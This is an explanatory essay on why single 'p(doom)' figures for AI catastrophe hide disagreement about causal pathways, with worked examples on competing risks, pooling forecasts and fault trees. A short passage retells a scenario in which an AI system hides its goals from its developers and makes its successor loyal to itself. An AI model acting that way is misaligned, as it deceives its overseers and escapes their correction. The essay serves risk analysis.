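# Why single catastrophe probabilities hide disagreement about causal pathways

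## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate, usually given as a percentage, of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster for humanity as a whole. It is informally called "p(doom)", after the notation P(X) for the probability of an event X. Researchers, company heads and policymakers have quoted such figures for years, but the figures reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks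 containment* (2026).

A probability of AI catastrophe is normally the total probability that AI causes a catastrophe by any route, from a terrorist releasing a virus engineered with AI to an AI system escaping human control.

### A degree of belief

Most familiar risk figures come from counting. Insurers, for example, know how often houses burn because they have records of many houses. No one has such a record for AI catastrophe, so a probability of AI catastrophe can only express a degree of belief. A person who answers 10% finds the event about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Grey and Segerie (2025) describe p(doom) as a subjective probability in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, and add that no standard method exists for calculating it.

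Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. Nobody can consistently give extinction a higher chance than "extinction or permanent loss of control", since the second includes the first. But consistency is a weak test. A stronger test for a weather forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days is whether it rained on about ten of them. An AI catastrophe that ended humanity would happen at most once, so there could be no similar record to check its probability against.

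Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger's figure because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public takes a senior scientist's number as an expert estimate. Gold is right about the missing record, so the difference between, say, 10% and 15% should carry little weight. The number can still be meaningful, because people often form degrees of belief about unrepeatable events, such as whether a particular war will break out. Some people who give figures for AI also acknowledge how rough they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called his own a "wild guess" in an interview that Fortune quotes.

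### What the question has to specify

A degree of belief must be about a definite event. "Doom" does not describe one until the person giving the probability specifies the outcome, the deadline, what the estimate is conditional on, and the causal role AI must play.

Extinction is the narrowest definition of AI catastrophe in common use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover as existential, including a permanent dystopia. Grey and Segerie note that "doom" can also mean the collapse of civilization or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Someone who expects AI systems to take over but leave people in reasonable comfort will give a low probability of extinction and a high probability of disempowerment.

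Two people who both give a 10% probability of catastrophe in the next decade can give very different figures for a later deadline. If one expects the danger to stay the same from decade to decade, their figure for the next hundred years must be about 65%, because the chance of getting through ten such decades is 0.9^10, or roughly 35%. If the other expects a single short dangerous period ending by the late 2030s, their figure for the century may be barely above 10%.

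The usual condition is that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. Write S for the event that this happens before the deadline, and read the upright bar as "given that":

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe | S) + P(not S) × P(catastrophe | not S)

Someone who thinks an event S has a 20% chance of happening, and that catastrophe has a 50% chance if S happens and no chance otherwise, can truthfully report either 50% (the probability given S) or 10% (the overall probability). Some of the starkest claims in this debate are conditional. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if it were built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial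 Superintelligence*). That claim does not address how likely anyone is to build superintelligence that way.

The causal role of AI is less obvious than the other three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to process surveillance data, a state could track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival, fearing that it would lose its forces, would come under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that AI would still have raised the risk of that war, but a respondent thinking only of machines that kill would leave it out of their estimate.

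### Four pathways

The nuclear case comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about how to classify AI risks. In 2019 most analysts sorted these risks into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that such a crisis could happen without anyone misusing AI or any system malfunctioning. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the conditions under which people compete, and how competition changes the way people build and use technology. They tell the three kinds of risk apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change. For misuse it is the malicious user's, and for accidents it is the careless engineer's. For structural risks, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the danger.

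Their "accidents" include every case of an AI system behaving in unintended ways, from a car that fails to detect a pedestrian to an AI that schemes against its developers. Hendrycks and colleagues separate these two cases by distinguishing four sources of risk: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). In plainer terms, the four pathways are misuse, structural risk, accident and misalignment.

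Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause the harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligent system to design an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and then to help make and release it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a similar motive. It hoped to bring about the end of the world, and in 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

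In misalignment, the AI system itself pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Grey and Segerie retell the AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional company keeps using its most capable system despite growing evidence that the system has goals of its own. The system hides these goals more carefully and, when given the job of designing its successor, makes the successor loyal to itself.

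An accident requires no such goals. For example, two armies might let AI systems answer cyberattacks at machine speed. If one system mistook a power failure for an attack and responded, the other side's system could retaliate, and the exchange could become a war before any officer could intervene, even though no human or AI intended one.

Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from competition, incentives or shifts in power, with no single culprit or faulty system, as in the nuclear crisis above.

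These pathways overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss runaway automated warfare under the AI race because competition would lead armies to automate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar point about a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Grey and Segerie use only three main causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic risk) and treat accidents as a factor that worsens all three. The fourfold scheme is therefore a useful convention, and anyone who assigns probabilities to the pathways has to say where an event with two causes belongs.

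### Figures side by side

The table sets out what five well-known people were estimating when they gave their figures.

| Who and when | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, earlier interview | 10–20% | AI systems "take over" | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | human extinction | none in the quoted words |
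| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | none given |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | ten years after powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | ten years after powerful AI |

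Hubinger's estimate is the most exact. His post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), names an outcome and a deadline. But as GDN Online noted, he did not spell out how AI would wipe people out. He did add that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that he mainly had misalignment in mind.

Hinton has made compatible statements about the chances of two different events. In the interview that Fortune quotes, the 10% to 20% is the chance that AI systems take control away from people, which people might survive. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a figure of 10% for extinction was "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

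The estimates from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, are hard to interpret because the outcome is loosely defined. Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. Scher and colleagues quote him elsewhere as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A pandemic that killed a billion people would presumably qualify, and a lasting world dictatorship might, though neither is extinction. Bengio's term, "catastrophic", covers an even wider range of outcomes.

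Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gives answers that range from 20% to 46% depending on the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists his estimates as 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, by which he means AI that makes human labour obsolete. Of that 20%, 11 points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The causal requirement for these other deaths is loose, since he counts them whether they follow directly from building AI or only occur in the period of rapid change shortly afterwards. His 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths and 15% for ways of ruining the future that involve neither, such as a permanent dystopia.

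Lists of p(doom) figures usually omit these details. Grey and Segerie list a dozen names with only a percentage after each, though they warn that deadlines and definitions vary. Their list gives 46% for Christiano and 10–20% for Hinton, which makes Christiano look more than twice as worried. But AI takeover is the only event in the table for which both have given a figure, and Christiano's 22% is just above the top of Hinton's range.

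### Two complaints about p(doom)

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on extinction risks, is mainly about this kind of confusion. It argues that "p(doom)" can refer to many different things, each with its own probability and its own questions whose answers would change someone's estimate, so people who don't say which they mean talk past each other. A commenter describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to human-level AI but expect such AI to be hard to align whenever it comes. They could give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100, and an opponent who heard only one of these figures would misjudge what they believe. The post also mentions a less obvious ambiguity, which is that some people report what their own reasoning implies, while others report what they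 believe after making allowance for everyone who disagrees with them. It recommends dropping the term and describing the exact class of events under discussion.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen calls the concept of a probability of doom "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make, which could make disaster almost inevitable or very unlikely. He had grown frustrated at hearing people in AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as though their own decisions did not affect the result.

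A total probability can account for people's choices by averaging over them, weighting each course of action by how likely people are to take it. But the average conceals how much the risk depends on the course taken. Christiano put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 15% overall, but at something like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. Nielsen's objection applies most strongly to the people who run AI companies, because their unconditional estimates include forecasts of their own conduct, which they can decide. Forecasters can largely meet the objection by stating the condition, such as "if development continues under present policies".

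Both complaints are largely about badly specified questions, and a more precise question would fix much of the problem, but it would not separate the pathways. Suppose everyone in the table estimated the probability that AI, by any route, causes the death of every human before the end of 2036 if present policies continue. Their answers would then be comparable and might be useful as summaries. But one respondent could answer 10% almost entirely because of engineered pandemics and another almost entirely because of misaligned machines, and defining "death", "2036" or "present policies" more precisely would not reveal this difference. Asking about a single pathway would reveal it, but the answer would no longer be a total across all pathways.

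## How opposite causal beliefs produce the same total

The total probability of catastrophe is the chance that at least one pathway leads to it, which is easiest to calculate from the chance that none does. Suppose someone gives misuse a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and misalignment a 20% chance, and thinks that neither affects the other. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total is 28%. Adding the two probabilities would give 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts the 2% chance of both happening twice.

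The same reasoning works for any number of independent pathways with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

P(total) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that the pathway would lead to catastrophe if no other pathway did so first. "Independent" means that learning the outcome of one pathway would not change anyone's estimates for the others.

### Two experts who agree on 20%

Imagine two experts who each put the total at about 20%.

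| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 17% | 1% |
| Misuse | 2% | 6% |
| Accident | 1% | 2% |
| Structural risk | 1% | 12% |
| **Total** | **20.3%** | **19.7%** |
| Total if misalignment risk halves | 12.1% | 19.3% |
| Total if structural risk halves | 19.9% | 14.3% |

If A and B exchanged only their totals, they would seem to agree. But a research programme that halved the risk of misalignment would cut A's total by about 8 points and B's by only 0.4. A treaty that halved structural risk would cut A's total by 0.4 points and B's by more than 5. They would therefore want to spend the same budget on very different things.

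Experts who mostly agree can also give very different totals. Suppose a third expert shares A's views on everything except misalignment, which they put at 40%, for a total of 42%. This expert sounds twice as worried as A, but the two agree about three of the four pathways and about which problem is the worst.

A total gives only one equation for four unknowns. Even with only two pathways, a total of 20% is compatible with 20% and 0%, 0% and 20%, about 10.6% for each, and everything in between. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong discussion, compares this to two people at a party who tell each other the average of some list of numbers. If both say "seven", they will probably assume that they agree, even if their lists have no number in common. The commenter thinks this leaves them worse off, because before they spoke they at least knew that they knew nothing about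 each other's lists.

No single pathway to catastrophe can be more likely than the total. If someone's total is 0.1%, each of their pathways is at or below 0.1%, and the split among them hardly matters. A higher total leaves more room for people to hold different beliefs about the pathways and still agree on the total.

### When the pathways are linked

A and B have the same total partly because the example treats their pathways as independent, but the pathways may well be linked. For instance, a reckless race between AI companies could make all four more likely at once. Fault trees are designed to show this kind of shared cause. If the dangers tend to occur in the same possible futures, they overlap more, so the total is lower for the same individual probabilities.

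At one extreme, the largest danger would strike in every future in which a smaller one would. The total is then the largest single probability, which is 17% for A and 12% for B. At the other extreme, no two dangers strike in the same future, and the total is the sum of the probabilities, which is 21% for both. Some causal links do make dangers less likely to occur together. For example, strict government control over AI might make misuse by terrorists less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely.

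So A's total must be between 17% and 21%, and B's between 12% and 21%. B's range is wider because B spreads the risk over more pathways, which leaves more room for overlap. Two people could agree on the probability of every pathway and still report different totals because they disagree about how the pathways are linked.

### When one catastrophe forestalls another

Extinction can happen only once, so if an engineered pandemic kills everyone in the 2040s, no AI system can take over in the 2050s. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. It is most familiar from medicine, where a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer.

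Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two dangers strike at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂. The chance that danger 1 strikes first, and does so before time t, is:

I₁(t) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t))

The term in the right-hand brackets is the chance that either danger has struck by time t. The fraction in front of it is danger 1's share of that chance. Since λ₂ appears in both, a change in danger 2 alters the figure for danger 1 even if danger 1 itself stays the same.

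Koller and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial. Without treatment, a disease such as lung cancer kills patients at a rate of 1 and everything else at a rate of 0.5, so the disease eventually accounts for two thirds of deaths. The drug halves the disease's rate and has no other effect. Other causes now account for half of all deaths instead of a third. Someone who looked only at deaths from other causes might conclude that the drug was dangerous, but those deaths increased because more patients lived long enough to die of something else.

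The same thing happens when people change their minds about timing. Suppose someone expects a 50% chance of an extinction-level pandemic designed with AI in the 2040s, and a 50% chance of a fatal AI takeover in the 2050s if humanity is still around. Their total is 75%, of which misuse contributes 50 points and misalignment 25. Then they read about rapid progress in AI and move the takeover risk forward to the 2030s. The total is still 75%, but misalignment now contributes 50 points and misuse only 25, although they have learned nothing new about pandemics.

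*Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a similar effect for AI and other dangers. It starts from a survey at a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. In the essay's model, the arrival of advanced AI five years sooner would cut the other 14 points by about 0.8, and ten years sooner by about 1.65. The danger from AI itself would have to grow by about 16% to cancel out the five-year gain.

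This makes "How likely is misalignment to cause a catastrophe?" an ambiguous question. It could mean the chance that misalignment would cause one if nothing else did so first, or the chance that it will actually be the cause. With constant rates, Expert A's 17% on the first reading becomes 16.7% on the second. The difference is larger for people who think disaster is likely. Someone who gives misalignment 90% and misuse 50% on the first reading should give misuse only a 22% chance of being the actual cause. A survey that did not specify the reading could get either 50% or 22% for misuse from this person.

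Competing risks also make it hard to work out what removing one pathway would do. Koller and colleagues point out that death records cannot show how long patients would live if lung cancer did not exist, because that depends on how it was eliminated. A new chemotherapy would not affect other diseases, but getting everyone to stop smoking would also prevent heart disease. *Understanding competing risks*, a paper on simulating such data, notes that the records also generally cannot show how the time when one cause would have killed a patient depends on the time for another.

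For AI, a better training method would be like the chemotherapy, and slowing the race between companies more like giving up smoking. The calculation in the table fits only the first kind of measure, because it halves misalignment and leaves everything else unchanged. If thousands of patient records cannot settle such questions, the answers for AI will have to depend heavily on judgment, because there are no records at all.

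### Scenarios made to fit a total

If a total cannot reveal its components, anyone who needs them has to ask for them or make them up. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, had to do the latter. The two economists wanted to know how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting in return for faster economic growth. They begin with a decision tree that leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, with a probability at each fork:

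- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, given that it arrives
- p₃: its goals are misaligned, given that it takes over
- p₄: it is not corrigible, given that its goals are aligned at first. In other words, it will not correct its goals if they later turn out to be harmful.

There are two ways for a takeover to end badly. The AI's goals can be wrong from the start, or they can begin well and go wrong later:

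p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for these four probabilities, so they invented nine scenarios whose totals roughly match figures that well-known people have given. They warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. Three of the scenarios have totals between 15% and 20%. The last two columns below are not in their paper but follow from the same inputs.

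| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total | Takeover that goes well | Total if p₂ is at most 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 5.7% |

In "Grok Will Know Better", AI will probably take over and probably run things well. In "Machines of Loving Grace", people will probably stay in charge, but a takeover would more likely than not end in disaster. A law that capped the chance of takeover at 30% would remove almost two thirds of the risk in the first scenario and none in the second. The benefits differ as well. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only if AI takes over, and they expect it to bring people lasting abundance only if that AI is also aligned and corrigible. The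 chance of such a takeover ranges from 6% to 65% across the three scenarios.

The published totals are unreliable targets for this kind of exercise. Growiec and Prettner report Paul Christiano's figure as about 50%, which is close to the 46% he gave for humanity ruining its future in any way. Their equation covers only AI takeover, for which he gave 22%. They also acknowledge leaving out accidents and deliberate misuse, so someone with worries like Expert B's could not express most of them in this tree. Even p₂ combines two different pathways, AI seizing power and people gradually handing it over to keep up with their competitors.

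### Pooling the answers of a group

Combining several people's answers hides more of the disagreement. Suppose three experts each assign a 10% chance to catastrophe through one pathway and 0% to every other. One chooses misuse, another misalignment and the third structural risk. All three totals are 10%, so the median (the middle answer) is also 10%. But the answers for each pathway are 10%, 0% and 0%, so the median for each is 0%. A report that listed only medians would give a 10% chance of catastrophe but a 0% chance for every pathway that could lead to it.

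The two main alternatives to the median are the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean for three experts, one converts each probability into odds (10% is 1 to 9), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. A single answer of 0% makes the product zero, so this method also gives 0% for every pathway in the example. The table replaces each 0% with 0.1%, as if the experts were slightly less certain.

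| Pooling method | Each pathway | Total rebuilt from the pooled pathways | Total pooled directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.5% | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| Mean | 3.4% | 9.9% | 10.2% |

All three methods give the same total when they pool the experts' totals directly, because the experts agree on that number. If the pathways are pooled first and then combined, only the mean gives nearly the same total. With the other two methods, the group's total depends on which step comes first.

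However, the geometric mean of odds has tended to do better than the mean on forecasting questions whose answers later became known, partly because it gives more weight to confident answers, which may reflect real knowledge. If an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with good information gives it 0.1%, the mean is about 5%, which barely reflects the insider's information. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. But if exactly one of several experts has the right model and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct probability.

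The choice therefore depends on why the experts gave such low figures. A biologist might put misalignment at 0.1% after studying it carefully or without having thought much about it. In the second case, the geometric mean of odds would treat a lack of interest as evidence.

Even the mean hides the disagreement in this group. It is 3.4% for every pathway, which none of the three experts believes, and it would be the same if all three had answered 3.4% to everything. Similarly, the average of A's and B's answers for misalignment is 9%, although one of them thinks the probability is nearly twice that and the other thinks it is negligible. To see this kind of disagreement in a survey that asks about separate pathways, such as the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, readers need the spread of individual answers as well as the pooled ones.

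### What a single total is good for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would prefer people to stop exchanging total probabilities. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests asking for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. This question would probably separate A from B, since A might propose strict tests for misaligned goals and B a treaty to end the race. Commenters objected that the question does not specify whose policy is meant and treats prevention as all or nothing, when most policies only reduce a risk. One thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the danger of AI takeover without ever giving a probability for it.

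This commenter has a point, because a total shows how large the overall risk is. Someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% will disagree about whether governments should treat AI as an emergency, and their estimates for separate pathways would add little to that argument. Growiec and Prettner use totals to calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to remove the risk. They find that even a low probability of doom would justify spending far more on safety than the world does now. They can reach that conclusion without knowing which pathway contributes most to the risk, but whoever spends the money will need to know that to decide where it should go.

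Totals also allow comparisons with other dangers. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, explains that existential risks can be ranked by how much each adds to the overall chance of catastrophe, as long as the catastrophes are about equally bad. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the overall risk this century at about one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. The wiki entry mentions two cases where such comparisons can fail. A future full of suffering would be much worse than an empty one, so its probability alone would understate its importance. And AI, unlike an asteroid, could also help humanity flourish, which a measure of risk ignores.

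Ord uses these comparisons to recommend how to divide resources. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post about his book, he argues that each risk should get resources in proportion to its share of the total if all risks are equally easy to reduce, or if nobody knows which are easier. The post criticizes him for making hardly any effort to find out which are easier. A single figure for AI is enough to divide money between AI and asteroids by this rule, but the recipients of the AI money then have to divide it again. By the same rule, A would spend about 81% of it on misalignment and B about 5%.

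An experiment offers a more surprising argument for totals. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million between three independent threats to humanity. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. The goal was for humanity to survive all three, so the best division maximized the product of the three survival probabilities. This can make a smaller increase in percentage points worth more than a larger one. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% (3.6%) is more than 4% of 80% (3.2%).

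In the first experiment, the 783 people who completed the task spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. In a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga concludes that showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, may be better than presenting the options one by one.

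The mistake matters less when the risks are small. A commenter on the summary pointed out that if each risk is at most 10%, one can more or less add up the reductions, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. For Expert A, whose risk from misalignment is 17%, a one-point cut in misalignment is worth about 19% more than a one-point cut in structural risk. Elga's proposal makes the total a good way to present results, but calculating the labels for these spending plans still requires an estimate for each risk.

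Relying on a total alone is most defensible when a measure acts on every pathway. The usual example is a general pause in AI development. If a pause halved all four risks in the first table, A's total would fall to 10.3% and B's to 10.2%. A and B could support the pause for opposite reasons without discovering that they disagreed.

A real pause would probably not be so even. Suppose one country paused alone. Its researchers would have time to halve the risk of misalignment, but its rivals would rush to overtake it, raising structural risk by half. A's total would fall from 20.3% to 12.6%, while B's would rise from 19.7% to 24.8%. A should therefore campaign for this pause and B against it, though nobody could have predicted this disagreement from their original totals.

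A pause would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligent AI would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but would also postpone any reduction it could bring in most other existential risks, such as a disaster involving synthetic biology. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the overall risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the sum of the others. For this decision, a total for AI seems to be exactly what one needs.

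But the case for a delay depends on how much of the AI risk it would remove. Suppose a delay halved the risk of misalignment but did not change the risk from the other three pathways, and that AI would end all other dangers if it arrived safely. A should then support the delay unless the chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime was above 9.3%, while B's limit would be 0.5%.

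## Fault trees and their use for AI catastrophe

Working out how a delay or a new safeguard would change a person's total probability of catastrophe requires knowing how that person thinks the causes combine. Engineers record such beliefs in a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it. They can calculate the event's probability from the probabilities of those causes, but even without numbers, the tree shows what its maker thinks has to go wrong for the event to happen.

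### A small fault tree

The analyst starts by defining the unwanted event, known as the top event, and puts its immediate causes beneath it. An AND gate connects the causes to the event if all of them must occur for it to happen, and an OR gate connects them if any one is enough. The analyst then looks for the causes of each cause, and stops at basic events, which are simple enough to estimate directly.

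Suppose an AI catastrophe happens if safeguards fail AND a threat is present. A threat is present if a malicious actor is trying to cause a catastrophe OR an AI system is misaligned. The basic events are independent, with probabilities of 30% for failed safeguards, 10% for a malicious actor and 20% for a misaligned system. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree:

P(threat) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

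P(catastrophe) = 0.3 × 0.28 = 8.4%

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one were removed. The two minimal cut sets in this tree are failed safeguards with a malicious actor and failed safeguards with a misaligned system. In a tree with thousands of parts, analysts can use the list of minimal cut sets to find weak points before estimating any probabilities. For example, a cut set with only one member means that a single failure would be enough to cause the top event.

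The two cut sets have probabilities of 3% and 6%. If they were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.97 × 0.94, or 8.8%. But both require the same safeguards to fail, so the chance of both occurring is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6%. Assuming independence puts that chance at only 0.18%, so the 8.8% total is too high because it subtracts too little for the overlap.

Importance measures show how much each basic event matters to the total. The table gives three common ones.

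| Basic event | Share of the risk removed if it never happens | Total if its probability halves | Total if it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail | 100% | 4.2% | 28% |
| Misaligned system | 64% | 5.7% | 30% |
| Malicious actor | 29% | 7.2% | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because preventing either member of a cut set disables it. The last column indicates what needs protecting. A malicious actor contributes the least to the present risk, but if one were certain to appear, the total would more than triple.

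Suppose a second expert swaps the probabilities of the two threats, giving 20% to a malicious actor and 10% to a misaligned system. The two experts would fund different research, but both expect the total to fall from 8.4% to 4.2% if better safeguards are half as likely to fail. They would agree that the total halves even if they disagreed about how likely the threats were, because the probability of safeguard failure multiplies everything else in the tree.

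This agreement depends on the safeguard working against both threats. Checking customers' identities might stop a terrorist from using an AI system, but it would do nothing about a misaligned system. Two people who disagree about the threats can still investigate together whether a safeguard works against both.

### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts with a first failure, such as a burst pipe in a nuclear reactor, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. The fuel stays intact if the emergency cooling starts, but otherwise it melts, and the tree branches again on whether the containment building holds. The two kinds of tree work well together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system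 would fail.

Simple versions of both trees treat many failures as independent. A Bayesian network, which has arrows from causes to their effects, does not need this assumption. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race between AI companies. In a race, safeguards have a 50% chance of failing and a misaligned system has a 30% chance of appearing. Without a race, both figures are 10%. The chance of a malicious actor is 10% either way. On average, the three basic events are as likely as before, but the total probability of catastrophe is now 10.2% instead of 8.4%, because a race tends to produce bad safeguards and misaligned systems at the same time.

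With the probability of each event held fixed, positive correlation between separate pathways lowers the total probability of catastrophe, because an OR gate joins them. But an AND gate joins failed safeguards and a misaligned system, which do harm only together, so positive correlation between those two raises the total.

The network's probabilities can also be updated with new evidence. If we learn that the safeguards failed, the probability of a race rises from 50% to 83%, and that of a misaligned system rises from 20% to 27%. However, the network requires more estimates, in this case six instead of three. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that large networks are also hard to compute and that experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated values for them.

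A race is a common cause, a condition that raises the probability of several branches at once. Analysts can include common causes in a fault tree, but only the ones they think of. Nuclear engineers learned how hard it is to identify them when they first applied fault trees to an entire power plant.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In March 1972, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed using fault trees to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study," he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

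Rasmussen's team faced a problem much like the one with AI catastrophe. They had no accidents to count, because no commercial reactor in the United States had ever suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. But pumps, pipes and valves had failed often enough to leave records, so the team could estimate the failure rates of these parts and use fault trees to combine them.

The study took three years and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, the chance of a core melt was therefore about one in 200 each year. According to the executive summary, a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. The NRC's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), reports that some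 officials had hoped to use such comparisons to prove that reactors were safe, and that the summary presented its very low figures with more confidence than the data justified.

The commission responded to criticism of the calculations by appointing a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method "sound" but the stated error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common causes.

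The worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the reactor's core. The study had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If instead one in every hundred single failures involved all three rods, the chance would be one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these two numbers, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

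A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a common cause could disable safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. This happened partly because the builders had broken rules about keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough to add water, but they repaired the valves in time.

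The last four valves failed during the fire because the supply of compressed air they shared had run out. The study's analysis instead assumed that they had failed at a random moment, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues compared this to calculating a 15% chance that a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank will go 500 miles on the next tank.

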